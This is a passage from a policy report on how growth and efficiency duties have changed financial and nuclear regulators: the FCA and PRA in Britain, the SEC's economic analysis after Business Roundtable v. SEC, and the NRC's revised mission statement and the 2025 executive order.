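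### Fewer open cases, but not fewer new ones

The FCA counts its enforcement work in "operations", each of which may involve several firms or people. The figures for 2023/24 come from Mondaq's *FCA enforcement end of term report* (2025), and the rest come from the FCA.

| Enforcement operations | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened during the year | 25 | 23 | 33 |
| Closed during the year | 60 | 81 | 36 |
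| Open at the end of March | 188 | 130 | 127 |

The objective took effect five months into the first of these years, so the table cannot show what enforcement was like beforehand. It can still help test the suspicion that the objective made the FCA more lenient.

The number of open FCA enforcement operations fell by almost a third in two years because the regulator closed old cases. It opened about as many operations in 2024/25 as the year before, and 43% more in 2025/26. New operations about harm to consumers rose from two to 12. If the FCA had become less willing to take enforcement action, the number of new cases should have fallen first.

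The FCA's closure of around 100 investigations without action since 2023 has a plausible explanation of its own. *FCA Enforcement Watch and beyond* describes it as a deliberate effort to clear old cases and concentrate on fewer, more important ones. New joint heads of enforcement took over in 2023, and new managers often make this kind of change. Dropping 100 investigations could still be considered lenient whatever the reason, but judging that would require reading the files to see how many of the cases were worth pursuing.

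FCA fines fell from £186.4 million in 2024/25 to £129.0 million in 2025/26, but the total is a poor guide to severity because a few large cases dominate it. The FCA fined seven firms in 2025/26, down from 16 the year before, but the average fine on a firm rose from about £11 million to about £17 million. It also fined more individuals, and criminal convictions rose from five to 17. Many of those cases will have begun years earlier, since 39 of the operations that had passed the investigation stage by March 2026 were more than five years old.

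The FCA argues that effective enforcement supports growth by maintaining trust. If so, the growth objective could justify more enforcement as easily as less, and nobody could predict which from the clause.

A new legal power changed the FCA's conduct much more visibly. In September 2022 the FCA introduced powers to cancel permissions that firms were not using. Cancellations rose in the next two full financial years, and the FCA attributes the rise to those powers. It cancelled 1,456 authorisations in 2024/25, but most of these firms were presumably inactive, so the total is weak evidence that the FCA became tougher.

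### Ministers, leaders and the clause

A change of leadership cannot explain why both regulators began to talk so much more about growth, because both kept the same heads when they got the objective. Sam Woods was running the PRA in 2019 and still ran it when he answered the prime minister's letter in January 2025, according to the PRA's *Our secondary objectives*. Rathi has led the FCA since 2020.

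Ministerial pressure can explain many of the FCA's reforms. The FCA proposed around 50 initiatives in reply to the prime minister's request for reforms, and had completed ten by the end of June 2025. It reported its progress in an annex to its annual report on the growth objective. Readers of that report cannot tell which reforms the FCA made because of the statute and which because the prime minister asked, and the FCA may not know either.

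The timing also suggests that ministers were the main cause of the regulators' change in behaviour. Outsiders saw little change in the first nine months, when the objective was in force but the new government had not yet taken office. Activity rose sharply after the letter of December 2024. Rule changes take a long time, so some of those that appeared in 2025 may have begun because of the clause. But the competition authority, which received no new objective, also changed its behaviour under the same political pressure.

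The largest single relaxation came from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. In December 2025 it judged that banks could hold less capital and lowered its benchmark from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. In the Lords debate, the Conservative peer Lord Altrincham called this the first cut since 2008 and gave the Lords committee and the government some of the credit. Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer who opposes much of the deregulation, listed easier capital requirements among the risks brought back under the new objective. But the 2023 clause binds only the PRA and the FCA, so the Financial Policy Committee could have made the same judgement without it.

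Jonathan Hill, another Conservative member of the committee, gave probably the fairest account of what the objective does. He had expected it to be "window dressing", but now thinks it has made a difference "in the hands of motivated Ministers" and that regulators who once resisted it have come to view it more favourably. He says the objective and its metrics gave Parliament a structure for questioning the regulators.

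Parliament required annual reports on the financial regulators' growth objective from the start, and a specialist committee spent more than a year on its first major inquiry into it. The regulators have had to explain themselves repeatedly in public to people who had read their previous answers. The older growth duty had no such structure, with patchy reporting and rare committee hearings.

### Too cautious, or not cautious enough?

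The Lords committee published the inquiry's report, *Growing pains*, in June 2025, with 34 recommendations for the regulators and the government. The committee concluded that both regulators had a "deeply entrenched culture of risk aversion". Nine months later Noakes saw encouraging signs but told the Lords that "the jury is still out" on whether the culture was changing deeply.

Much of the evidence for excessive caution came from firms. One employed 78 compliance officers for Britain alone and 73 for 40 other countries. The head of an insurance broker told the committee that regulation cost his company at least six times as much in Britain as in its next most expensive country. Both companies have an interest in lighter rules, and the first firm's staffing may reflect where it does its riskiest business. The committee asked the government to compare regulatory costs across countries, but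 the government replied that direct comparison was difficult. The committee then formally challenged the government's position, according to A&O Shearman's *House of Lords Committee challenges UK government response to report on growth and competitiveness* (2025).

The committee also noticed that firms were much more critical in private than in public. Miles Celic, who runs the lobby group TheCityUK, passed on one person's fear that public criticism would bring an "enforcement punishment beating". His account is second-hand, and nobody produced a case of such retaliation. But fear of enforcement can affect how firms behave even if it is unjustified, and a growth objective that doesn't apply to enforcement decisions does nothing to reassure them.

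Susan Kramer and the Green peer Natalie Bennett think the danger is that the growth objective will loosen regulation too much. Kramer sat on the parliamentary commission that investigated banking after the 2008 crisis, and she recalled that the bankers who caused it had wanted above all to outperform foreign rivals and make higher profits. She sees the same motives in the new objective. She said she could see the deregulation but "cannot see the growth". The risks she says are being reintroduced include the end of the bonus cap, weaker personal accountability for senior managers and looser rules for insurers.

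Bennett argued that robust regulation is incompatible with trying to make the financial sector bigger, because a bigger sector brings more fraud and money laundering. She cited Market Financial Solutions, a specialist lender that collapsed the month before the debate, with creditors claiming a shortfall of £1.3 billion. One failed lender does not show that the growth objective weakened regulation, and she did not claim that the regulators had relaxed a rule that would have prevented the collapse. She added that she was one of the few speakers with no financial interests to declare, and that the committee's report did not represent the views of civil society groups who share her concerns.

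Neither side can prove its case with the official metrics, which, according to Noakes, cover little beyond the regulators' own processes. An editorial in the trade publication GlobalCapital, *FCA and PRA's growth objective is not fit for purpose*, calls on the government to clarify the objective or scrap it. Experience abroad offers little guidance so far. Kramer quoted the legal scholar Kern Alexander, who told the committee that many countries had used secondary objectives for 25 or 30 years without reaching any conclusion about whether they work.

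### The Singapore model

In interviews with the Bank's evaluators, people compared the PRA most often with regulators in Singapore and Hong Kong. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has something close to a dual mandate, since its mission includes promoting both economic growth and a "sound and progressive financial centre". It gives the promotional work to a separate group with offices in London, New York, Beijing and Shanghai, and judges success mainly by net new jobs in finance and growth in the value the industry adds. Staff rotate between that group and supervision. Hong Kong's insurance regulator also has a market development team that collects complaints and ideas from firms and passes them to the people who write the rules.

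Johnson said that when he opened an office in Singapore, the authority sent two people to London to help with the paperwork. They suggested schools for his employees' children and offered him some government money to manage. He wants British regulators to behave the same way.

The British clause goes less far than Singapore's. It covers growth in the whole economy, and the FCA interprets it as not requiring the regulator to grow the financial sector where that might harm growth elsewhere. Britain has still begun to copy parts of the Singapore model. The government has opened a "concierge" service for foreign financial firms, and the FCA has established a presence in the United States and the Asia-Pacific region. The FCA also assigns a case officer to every firm in its sandbox, where companies test new products under supervision. The Bank's evaluators saw an advantage in a dedicated team,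 because firms know whom to call, but warned that its staff might focus too narrowly on growth. Rotating staff, as Singapore does, is one way to address this, but supervisors may then oversee banks they were trying to attract a year earlier.

### How much failure is acceptable?

The FCA has tried to get ministers to share responsibility for the risks. It has discussed with them measures of "tolerable failures" or "tolerable harm", which would set out how many more failed firms and harmed customers the country should accept in return for growth. Rathi wants an open debate about this so that the FCA's approach to risk can last.

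Lilley thought investors should decide what risks to take with their own money, and suspected that the regulators mainly wanted protection from blame. That may be so, but fear of blame is a large part of the risk aversion the committee complained about. Another member, Lord Vaux, conceded that it is easy for politicians to demand more tolerance of risk when regulators will take the blame if something goes wrong.

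The committee did not fully agree that ministers should set a risk appetite, but it asked them to use their strategy for financial services to be more specific about what they expected. Noakes told the Lords that the strategy, published in July 2025, did not address the question.

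## The US Securities and Exchange Commission: economic considerations that courts enforce

British regulators can usually satisfy a duty to consider something by adding a section to a board paper. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a duty that uses much the same verb, but courts have struck down SEC rules for breaching it. The SEC regulates American securities markets, including about 3,600 public companies worth $47 trillion, according to Gulliver's (2024) testimony to a House hearing.

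The SEC's stated mission is to protect investors, keep markets fair and efficient, and "facilitate capital formation", which means helping businesses raise money. The legal duty is narrower and dates from 1996. When the SEC writes a rule and has to decide whether it serves the public interest, it must consider investor protection and whether the rule "will promote efficiency, competition, and capital formation". An older provision in the U.S. Code (2005) already required it to consider a rule's impact on competition. The 1996 clause does not rank these considerations, mention quantification, or require benefits to exceed costs.

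The SEC's duty to consider economic effects gets its force from a second law, the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". A rule fails that test if the agency ignored something its statute told it to consider. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, went further in 2005. It held that the SEC must determine a rule's economic implications "as best it can", and faulted a rule on independent directors of mutual funds because the SEC had not adequately considered what it would cost the funds. In 2010 it found another SEC analysis incomplete because the agency had not checked whether existing law already protected investors. After these cases, the SEC had to analyse a rule's economic effects competently as well as consider them.

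### The shareholder nomination rule

Shareholders elect a company's directors, mostly by returning voting materials that the company sends out before its annual meeting. Those materials usually list only the existing board's candidates. A shareholder who wants to nominate someone else can send out separate materials and campaign for votes, but this is expensive.

In 2010 the SEC voted three to two to make companies include shareholders' board candidates in their proxy materials. To nominate a candidate, a shareholder or group had to have held at least 3% of the votes for three years and could not be trying to take control of the company. The rule let shareholders fill at most a quarter of the board, or one seat on a very small board.

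The SEC expected the rule to save shareholders printing and postage costs, help them act together and improve board performance. It accepted that companies would have extra costs and that contests might distract managers, but concluded that the benefits justified the costs. The Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce, which both represent companies, challenged the rule in court, and the SEC suspended it until the case was over.

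Ginsburg (2011), writing for a unanimous three-judge panel in *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, began with the cost of fighting an election. The SEC had suggested that directors' duties to their company might stop them from spending its money to oppose a shareholder's candidate. Ginsburg found no evidence that boards had ever held back for this reason. The American Bar Association had told the SEC that those same duties would compel a board to oppose a candidate it thought less suitable. The SEC had also argued that the 3% threshold would keep contests rare, but the frequency of contests is not evidence of how much a company spends on each one.

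The SEC neither estimated that spending nor explained why it could not, although figures were available. The Chamber had reported that recent contests cost between $4 million and $14 million at larger companies, and between $800,000 and $3 million at smaller ones. The SEC expected 45 companies a year, not counting investment funds, to receive nominations. If every nomination led to a contest at those prices, the total would be between $36 million and $630 million a year. An estimate that wide, based on figures from an opponent of the rule, would have been of limited use.

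The SEC's clearest error was to assume that shareholders would use the rule often when estimating its benefits, but rarely when estimating its costs. If each contest brings a benefit *b* and a cost *c*, then *n* contests are worth *n*(*b* − *c*), so a smaller *n* can shrink a loss but cannot turn it into a gain. Ginsburg accepted the SEC's forecast that 51 companies and funds a year would receive nominations, down from a forecast of 269 before it tightened the eligibility rules. But the SEC had left out how many of these contests would simply replace contests of the older kind.

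The SEC made a similar mistake about state law. It attributed costs such as distracted managers to shareholders' existing state-law right to elect directors, not to the new rule. But the rule's purpose was to make that right easier to use, and the SEC counted the benefits of the extra election contests while dismissing their costs.

The evidence on whether outside candidates make good directors was mixed. Critics had submitted a study in which companies did 19% to 40% worse than their peers in the two years after dissidents won seats. The SEC discounted studies like this because it doubted their methods, and relied on two others. It admitted that the long-term findings of one were "difficult to interpret". Ginsburg called both "relatively unpersuasive" and held that they could not support the SEC's conclusion.

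The court also found that the SEC had avoided a serious question about union and government pension funds, which might threaten to nominate a director to win concessions for workers. And it objected to applying the rule to mutual funds, where one board often oversees all of a manager's funds and an outsider elected at a single fund would require separate meetings. One of the SEC's replies was that this cost would arise only if shareholders elected the outsider. Ginsburg called that "an unutterably mindless reason" for including the funds.

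The court struck down the rule in July 2011 without holding that shareholder nominations were a bad idea, and the SEC was free to try again with a better analysis. Shareholders also kept a slower route, because the SEC had separately stopped companies from excluding proposals to set up a nomination procedure. The business groups did not challenge that change.

### Who should weigh the evidence?

Hamermesh, writing on a Widener law school blog, called the ruling "a remarkable display of judicial activism". His main objection was that the SEC had read the research on both sides and said which findings it trusted, and the judges then decided for themselves that those studies were weak.

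Other critics worry about how this kind of review affects rule-making in general. Nagy, in *The Costs of Mandatory Cost-Benefit Analysis in SEC Rulemaking*, accepts that such analysis can improve rules when the SEC chooses to use it, but argues that it becomes a burden when courts impose it. Kraus and Raso, in *Rational Boundaries for SEC Cost-Benefit Analysis*, think that strict procedures designed for departments under the president do not suit a commission whose members vote. One likely reason is that a late compromise between commissioners can make the analysis out of date. Kraus and Raso also blame the SEC for leaving the courts to define what its statutes required, after failing for years to do so itself.

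The usual reply is that Congress required the analysis, and that a duty to consider something means little if nobody checks. This is a good defence of the court's objection to the contradictions, which a careful reader could find without knowing anything about company boards. It is a weaker defence of how the court treated the studies, because choosing between imperfect studies is part of an expert agency's job and the statute does not require conclusive evidence. If the court had struck down the rule for its contradictions alone, the court's critics would have had much less to complain about.

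Some critics of the ruling also found fault with the rule. *The Long Road Back* (2012) calls the rule "clearly flawed" but expresses doubt that poor cost-benefit analysis was the reason, and therefore that more economics would fix how the SEC makes decisions.

### What the SEC changed

In January 2012 the SEC's inspector general also criticised its economic analysis. On 16 March the SEC's lawyers and economists emailed new guidance to its rule-writing divisions (SEC, 2013). The guidance required staff to explain why a rule was needed, describe the world without it as a baseline, discuss reasonable alternatives and assess the likely economic effects of each. Only alternatives within the SEC's legal powers counted as reasonable (Hamilton, 2012). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2013) presents the baseline as a response to the 2010 ruling that the SEC had failed to examine existing protections.

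The guidance also brought economists into rulemaking earlier. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, told Congress that economists "must play a central role in rulemaking", American Banker reported. The SEC's economics division had 60 people, according to *Increased Role for Economics at the SEC*, a page by the consultancy Economists Incorporated. The division's head described staff who published in peer-reviewed journals and worked with academics, in a speech reproduced by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance as *The Expanded Role of Economists in SEC Rulemaking* (2012).

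The wording of the 1996 clause did not change during this period. It had been law for 15 years when the SEC lost the nomination case, and the guidance followed within eight months. The inspector general and Republicans in Congress were pressing for the same thing, so the ruling was not the only cause. Still, the sequence suggests that the risk of having rules struck down in court changed the SEC's procedures more than the clause's wording did.

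The SEC's *Economic Analysis* page says that the guidance creates no enforceable rights, though companies can still sue under the statute.

It is harder to show that the rules themselves improved. *SEC Regulatory Analysis*, by Ellig and Peirce, scored the economic analysis behind several rules that predate the guidance. It found the analysis "significantly inferior" to that of executive agencies, according to ThinkAdvisor (2014). This is a reasonable case for reform, but scores for older rules cannot show whether the guidance improved later ones. The scores also measure the quality and use of the analysis, not how well the rules worked. Ellig and Peirce worked at the Mercatus Center, which generally favours lighter regulation.

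*The Evolving Role of Economic Analysis in SEC Rulemaking* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) recounts a vote on a rule that made firms selling bundles of mortgages keep some of the risk, with an exemption for mortgages that met a set standard. The SEC's economists had identified risky features in loans that the exemption would cover. Their analysis clearly informed Commissioner Luis Aguilar's reasoning, since he said the finding worried him, but he still voted for the rule, partly because regulators would review the exemption periodically.

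### How far the ruling reached

*The Political Economy of Financial Rulemaking After Business Roundtable*, a student note in the Virginia Law Review, suggested that the ruling might be among the most significant administrative law cases in a generation. It argued that if the court stuck to its reasoning, federal agencies could no longer rely on the formulaic analyses they had produced since the 1980s.

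When for-profit colleges relied on Ginsburg's decision against the Department of Education, the D.C. Circuit declined to apply it, calling it "easily distinguishable". Ginsburg had described the SEC's obligation as "unique", so an agency without a similar clause was always likely to face an easier test.

Business groups have kept citing the ruling in their arguments against the SEC. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited it on 13 pages of one brief to the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court.

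Results now depend a good deal on which judges hear the case. In 2020 the SEC tightened its rules for proxy advisers, the firms that tell investors how to vote, and in 2022 it withdrew some of the new requirements. Business groups that had wanted the stricter rules sued in two places. In the Fifth Circuit, Judge Edith Jones mocked the SEC's concern about burdens on the advisers as "pearl-clutching", and her panel then found its explanation arbitrary, according to Cooley PubCo. The Sixth Circuit upheld the same withdrawal by two votes to one in *Chamber of Com. of the United States v. SEC* (Gibbons, 2024). The Fifth Circuit objected to how the SEC explained its change of mind, and any American agency has to explain such a change. But the dispute shows that close review can obstruct an agency when it removes requirements as well as when it adds them. British courts mostly ask whether a regulator's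 reading of its duties is rational, which leaves less room for this kind of disagreement.

### Why enforcement mostly escapes

The 1996 clause applies when the SEC is "engaged in rulemaking" or reviewing the rules of bodies such as stock exchanges. It does not apply when the SEC decides to investigate or sue a firm. An accused firm therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that the SEC did not estimate how the case would affect capital formation.

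Rules are also easier to challenge than enforcement actions. A trade association can sue before a rule takes effect and spread the legal costs over hundreds of members, while a firm under investigation usually has to wait for the SEC to bring a case and then fight it alone. If the SEC drops a case, investors who think it was too lenient can do very little, because American courts generally refuse to review a decision not to take enforcement action.

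Economic review can still affect enforcement indirectly, since the SEC cannot punish anyone for breaking a rule that a court has struck down. It may also encourage the SEC to make policy by suing firms, which requires no economic analysis. A large shift to lawsuits should have reduced the number of new rules, but Gulliver, a critic, complained in 2024 of an "unprecedented rulemaking agenda" under Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair.

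### From "consider" to "choose"

Some members of Congress want a much stronger verb. In June 2026 the Republican Ann Wagner offered a new text of the SEC Reform and Restructuring Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9329* (2026). It would make the SEC compare the available alternatives, including not regulating, and choose the one that "maximizes benefits net of costs, to the extent practicable". A version from the previous Congress, printed in a U.S. House of Representatives committee report, did not include "to the extent practicable".

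The SEC can currently choose any lawful option if it has analysed the economic effects properly and can explain its choice. Under the bill, it would also have to show that no practicable alternative had higher net benefits. Opponents of a rule would then have a reason to propose as many alternatives as they could, because the SEC would have to rebut each one in court.

The bill would apply to statements of "general applicability and future effect", so this test would not cover decisions about a single firm either. A separate title of the bill deals with how to count violations in enforcement.

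### The proposal to add "innovation"

In 2023, a House bill on digital assets such as cryptocurrencies proposed adding "innovation" to the SEC's economic considerations of efficiency, competition and capital formation. *The SEC's Mission* (Dunshee, 2023) quotes an opinion article in The Hill that predicted this small change would have a "monumental impact". Dunshee herself thought it would give people who want to rein in the SEC "another tool in their toolbox".

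Dunshee is probably right about rules. An analysis that ignored innovation would be open to challenge, as the analysis of the nomination rule was, although companies can already raise many of the same points under efficiency and competition. The extra word would have little effect on enforcement, because a cryptocurrency firm that the SEC was suing could not use it as a defence.

Congress has not added the word. The House Rules Committee's *Text of H.R. 3633, the CLARITY Act of 2025* (2025), the next major digital-asset bill, has no section on the SEC's mission in its table of contents. Two later drafts from the Senate Banking Committee had a section called "Modernization of the Securities and Exchange Commission mission", but it is not in the table of contents of the committee's 2026 version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*.

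In July 2026 Senator Cynthia Lummis released a merged Senate text of the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act and warned that the coming weeks were probably "the last real chance we will have for years" (Markets Media, *Updated Text for Digital Asset Market Clarity Act Released*, 2026). On 15 September most Democrats and a handful of Republicans blocked the bill (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The motion to take it up failed 49 to 50, and the bill was still pending in late October (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026). It will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in January 2027.

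## Nuclear regulators: safety separated from promotion, then efficiency added

Congress has changed the aims of American nuclear regulation twice, whereas it has not changed the SEC's list of economic considerations since 1996. In 1974 it separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation, leaving the regulator responsible for safety and security. In 2024 it told that regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to add efficiency to its mission statement. A mission statement is an agency's own summary of its purpose and does not change its legal powers.

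### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Commission took over America's nuclear programme from the army in 1947. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and gave the commission a dual mandate to promote the industry and to regulate it. The commission paid for reactor research, helped fund early power plants and encouraged utilities to build more. It also decided whether those plants were safe enough to license.

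Critics thought that an agency whose success depended on a growing industry would be slow to find fault with it. At public hearings on emergency cooling systems, which began in 1972, they produced documents showing that some of the commission's experts doubted systems it had accepted. Once the public had seen those experts overruled, it was hard to argue for keeping promotion and safety in one agency, even though the people who develop reactors often know most about how they fail.

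The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Its promotional work went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and its licensing and regulation went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Mission Statement Update Options Pursuant to Subsection 501(a) of the ADVANCE Act* (Ezell, Gamin and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 1983 Supreme Court ruling on the purpose of the split, which was to "prevent safety from being compromised by promotional concerns".

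The NRC inherited the old commission's regulatory staff, and their habits outlasted the dual mandate. Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's inquiry into the accident found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's regulation. The NRC then overhauled its requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. The accident seems to have changed the agency's conduct more quickly than the new mandate had.

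### What "adequate protection" requires

Under the 1954 Act, which is still in force, the NRC may license a reactor only if it finds that the public will have "adequate protection". The Act does not define the phrase. In practice the NRC looks for "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection, which is less than a guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

In 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may weigh cost against the extra safety when it goes beyond that minimum. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had challenged an NRC rule that let the agency consider cost when deciding whether to order improvements at plants it had already licensed. The court struck down the rule because it did not clearly separate the two situations, and the NRC issued a clearer one in 1988.

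Suppose a $20 million improvement would halve the chance of a severe accident at a plant, from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 200,000. If such an accident would expose the surrounding population to a combined radiation dose of 2 million person-rem (the sum of everyone's individual doses), the improvement would avoid an expected 10 person-rem a year, or 200 over 20 years. At $5,000 per person-rem, this is worth $1 million. The NRC would not order the improvement as an addition beyond adequate protection, because the cost is 20 times the benefit. If the plant needed the improvement for adequate protection, the NRC would have to order it regardless of cost.

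Adequate protection therefore works like the safety floor in the earlier example of the four licensing options, except that the NRC can still require more safety above the floor if the benefits justify the cost. Where the NRC sets the floor determines which measures must pass that test. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, it ordered American plants to obtain portable pumps and generators. It treated most of this equipment as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the cost. Its staff also proposed filters to trap radioactive material that some reactors might have to vent in an accident. The commissioners treated the filters as going beyond adequate protection, and in 2015 they decided not to require them.

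### A weaker clause than the first draft

In July 2024, President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, a bipartisan law meant to speed up the licensing of new reactors. Section 501 gave the NRC a year to update its mission statement to include a commitment to regulate efficiently and "not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

Ezell and colleagues, who are lawyers at the NRC, traced how the section developed.

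| Version | What it would change | What it included about benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion draft, July 2023 | The 1974 Act itself | The NRC's mission would include to "improve the general welfare" |
| Later House bill | Only the mission statement | Regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy's potential to improve the general welfare |
| ADVANCE Act, July 2024 | Only the mission statement, which must stay consistent with the 1954 and 1974 Acts | Regulation should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society |

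The first draft of the Act would have added a new objective to the NRC's founding law, but the final version left that law unchanged. Senator Tom Carper, one of the Act's original sponsors, told the Senate he did not believe section 501 required the NRC to do anything it was not already doing. In *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083* (2025), the NRC's chair at the time pointed out that an instruction to avoid unnecessary limits implies that some limits are necessary.

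Congress could still have expected some effect on how NRC staff work. Ezell and colleagues think mission statements help to shape an agency's culture. They warned that putting "efficiently" at the start of the statement might make staff and the public think the NRC would put efficiency before safety.

The lawyers drafted four versions, all of which kept the phrase "adequate protection" and closely followed Congress's wording on unnecessary limits. The commissioners chose none of them. In January 2025 they adopted a text proposed by Commissioners David Wright, a Republican, and Bradley Crowell, a Democrat. The NRC's report to Congress, *Mission Alignment* (2025), sets out the new text.

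| | Old statement | New statement |
|---|---|---|
| What the NRC does | "licenses and regulates" civilian use of radioactive materials | "protects public health and safety" by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology |
| Safety standard | "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" | None named |
| Efficiency | Not mentioned | "efficient and reliable licensing, oversight, and regulation" |
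| Society | Not mentioned, apart from public health, safety and security | "for the benefit of society and the environment" |

The commissioners went further than Congress had asked. Section 501 told the NRC not to limit the use of nuclear technology unnecessarily, while the commissioners' word "enabling" suggests helping. Their sentence also describes safety regulation oddly, because the NRC sometimes protects the public by refusing to let someone use a technology. Hanson preferred to keep Congress's phrase about unnecessary limits. He thought the words about benefiting society were redundant, since NRC staff could carry them out only by ensuring adequate protection.

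Wright proposed the statement's wording in a vote signed on 20 December 2024, a month before President Trump took office. The NRC approved the statement four days after the inauguration.

### Can the NRC count the benefits of nuclear power?

Ezell and colleagues concluded that the NRC had no legal authority to consider the wider social costs and benefits of nuclear power, and that doing so would conflict with its non-promotional role. They had in mind proposals such as one from the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, that the NRC consider the harm to health and the climate from refusing a reactor at a site where a fossil-fuel plant could be built instead.

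The Breakthrough Institute's *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society* takes the opposite view, arguing that the NRC has had both the authority and the duty to consider these benefits since its creation but has not done so. Some support for this comes from the opening section of the 1954 Act, under which atomic energy should "make the maximum contribution to the general welfare". Wright noted in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-24-0083* that the 1974 Act did not change this.

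However, the licensing test leaves little room for such benefits. As Hanson explained, the NRC must issue a licence once it finds that the applicant has met its requirements. A safe reactor will therefore get a licence even if nobody needs the electricity. Under the 1987 ruling, a reactor's usefulness cannot make up for failing the test.

The Breakthrough Institute has a stronger case on decisions above the minimum, where the NRC already weighs costs. Marzano (2025), in *Commissioner Marzano's Comments on SECY-24-0083*, cited a 1979 memo in which the NRC's top lawyer found "ample room" to consider costs to customers and the need for power, provided that safety always came first. Marzano agreed with the lawyers that the NRC's mandate had not changed, but saw value in considering benefits to society neutrally. He did not want to use cost-benefit analysis to direct safety decisions.

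Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, had objected to the bill before it passed. Lyman (2024), in *"ADVANCE Act" Actually a Retreat on Nuclear Power Safety*, said it would "erase 50 years of independent nuclear safety oversight" and make the NRC protect the industry's finances. This exaggerated the text, because Section 501 does not mention the industry's finances and requires the NRC to stay consistent with the 1974 split.

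Lyman also predicted that the NRC would enforce only the "bare minimum". Wright describes the law similarly. He compared adequate protection to a baseball strike zone and said the NRC must make its safety finding once an applicant reaches that standard, "no more and no less". Lyman thinks stopping at the minimum is dangerous, while Wright thinks going further can leave the NRC "paralyzed chasing absolute safety".

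### The executive order of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, ordering the NRC to reform itself. The order cites section 501 and uses the words "Just as the Congress directed" to introduce the addition of "facilitating nuclear power" to the NRC's mission, but Congress had directed something weaker. The order also required the NRC to consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security when licensing reactors. Seven months earlier, the NRC's lawyers had advised that the law did not allow it to weigh benefits like these in its safety findings.

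An executive order cannot amend an Act of Congress, so the NRC must still find that each reactor provides adequate protection. But the order requires the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and applications to keep existing ones running within a year. It also gave the NRC 18 months, until late November 2026, to finish rewriting its regulations. It is easier to check whether the NRC meets these deadlines than whether regulation limits nuclear power "unnecessarily".

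The NRC's leadership also changed when Trump dismissed Hanson in June 2025 and another commissioner, Annie Caputo, announced her resignation the next month. The law still separates promotion from regulation, as it has since 1974, when Congress gave promotion to the Energy Department's predecessor to keep it away from the regulator. But Energy Department officials have joined a board steering the NRC's reforms, and the White House took the lead in revising its regulations, according to E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*.

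The NRC has also lost many staff. Its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* records that 289 employees left and 17 joined in the six months to March 2026, at an agency with the equivalent of about 2,300 full-time staff. In September 2025, Commissioner Crowell told a Senate committee that the NRC faced "an unsustainable dynamic" of more work with fewer resources, according to Energy Central. That November, an Energy Department lawyer told a conference that the NRC would almost certainly grow in the coming years. *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, called on the NRC to improve how it assesses its staffing needs, because the agency expects many more applications.

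The new mission statement was therefore in force for only four months before the order arrived. Its main visible product in that time was guidance for staff, which senior managers sent to the commissioners on 2 May 2025. Under the guidance, safety and security are the "North Star" for all decisions, and staff should also consider what can go right as well as wrong, respond to the pace of society's needs and accept mistakes as part of learning. The guidance might have changed the NRC's culture over several years, but nobody can now separate its effect from the order's.

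### New rules

The NRC has been rewriting its rules very quickly. In a September 2026 letter, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, senior Democrats on the congressional spending committees, counted 27 rulemakings covering 47 regulations, plus 71 guidance documents (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

The biggest is a 553-page proposal on reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes it as possibly the most consequential in a generation. The NRC completed the first major change to its reactor rules under the order on 22 October 2026. It lets companies support an application with test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has already authorised, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how their reactor differs from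 the one already tested. The NRC justifies the rule partly by saying it contributes to the "safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology, a phrase from the new mission statement. The statement has clearly influenced how the NRC explains its rules, but the NRC wrote this one because the order instructed it to.

Eight days later the NRC finished a rule to speed up hearings in which opponents challenge a licence. The rule is meant to resolve most cases in about a year, Newsroom America reported. In November the NRC narrowed the role of its independent committee of safety experts, which will concentrate on new designs and important safety issues. The committee's chairman supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The NRC said the change would help meet the order's deadlines.

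The radiation proposal may change companies' obligations more. Companies must currently keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when the doses are already below the legal limits. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to replace this duty with fixed thresholds, which would move radiation protection closer to a pure safety floor. Supporters can reasonably argue that companies spend a lot of money avoiding tiny doses. Kaptur and Murray asked for the scientific basis for the change and for ten years of data on workers' exposure, so that anyone could later measure its effect.

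In March 2026 the NRC completed a major reform by publishing Part 53, a new set of licensing rules designed to suit many types of reactor. Congress had ordered it in 2019, long before the new mission statement.

### Faster licensing

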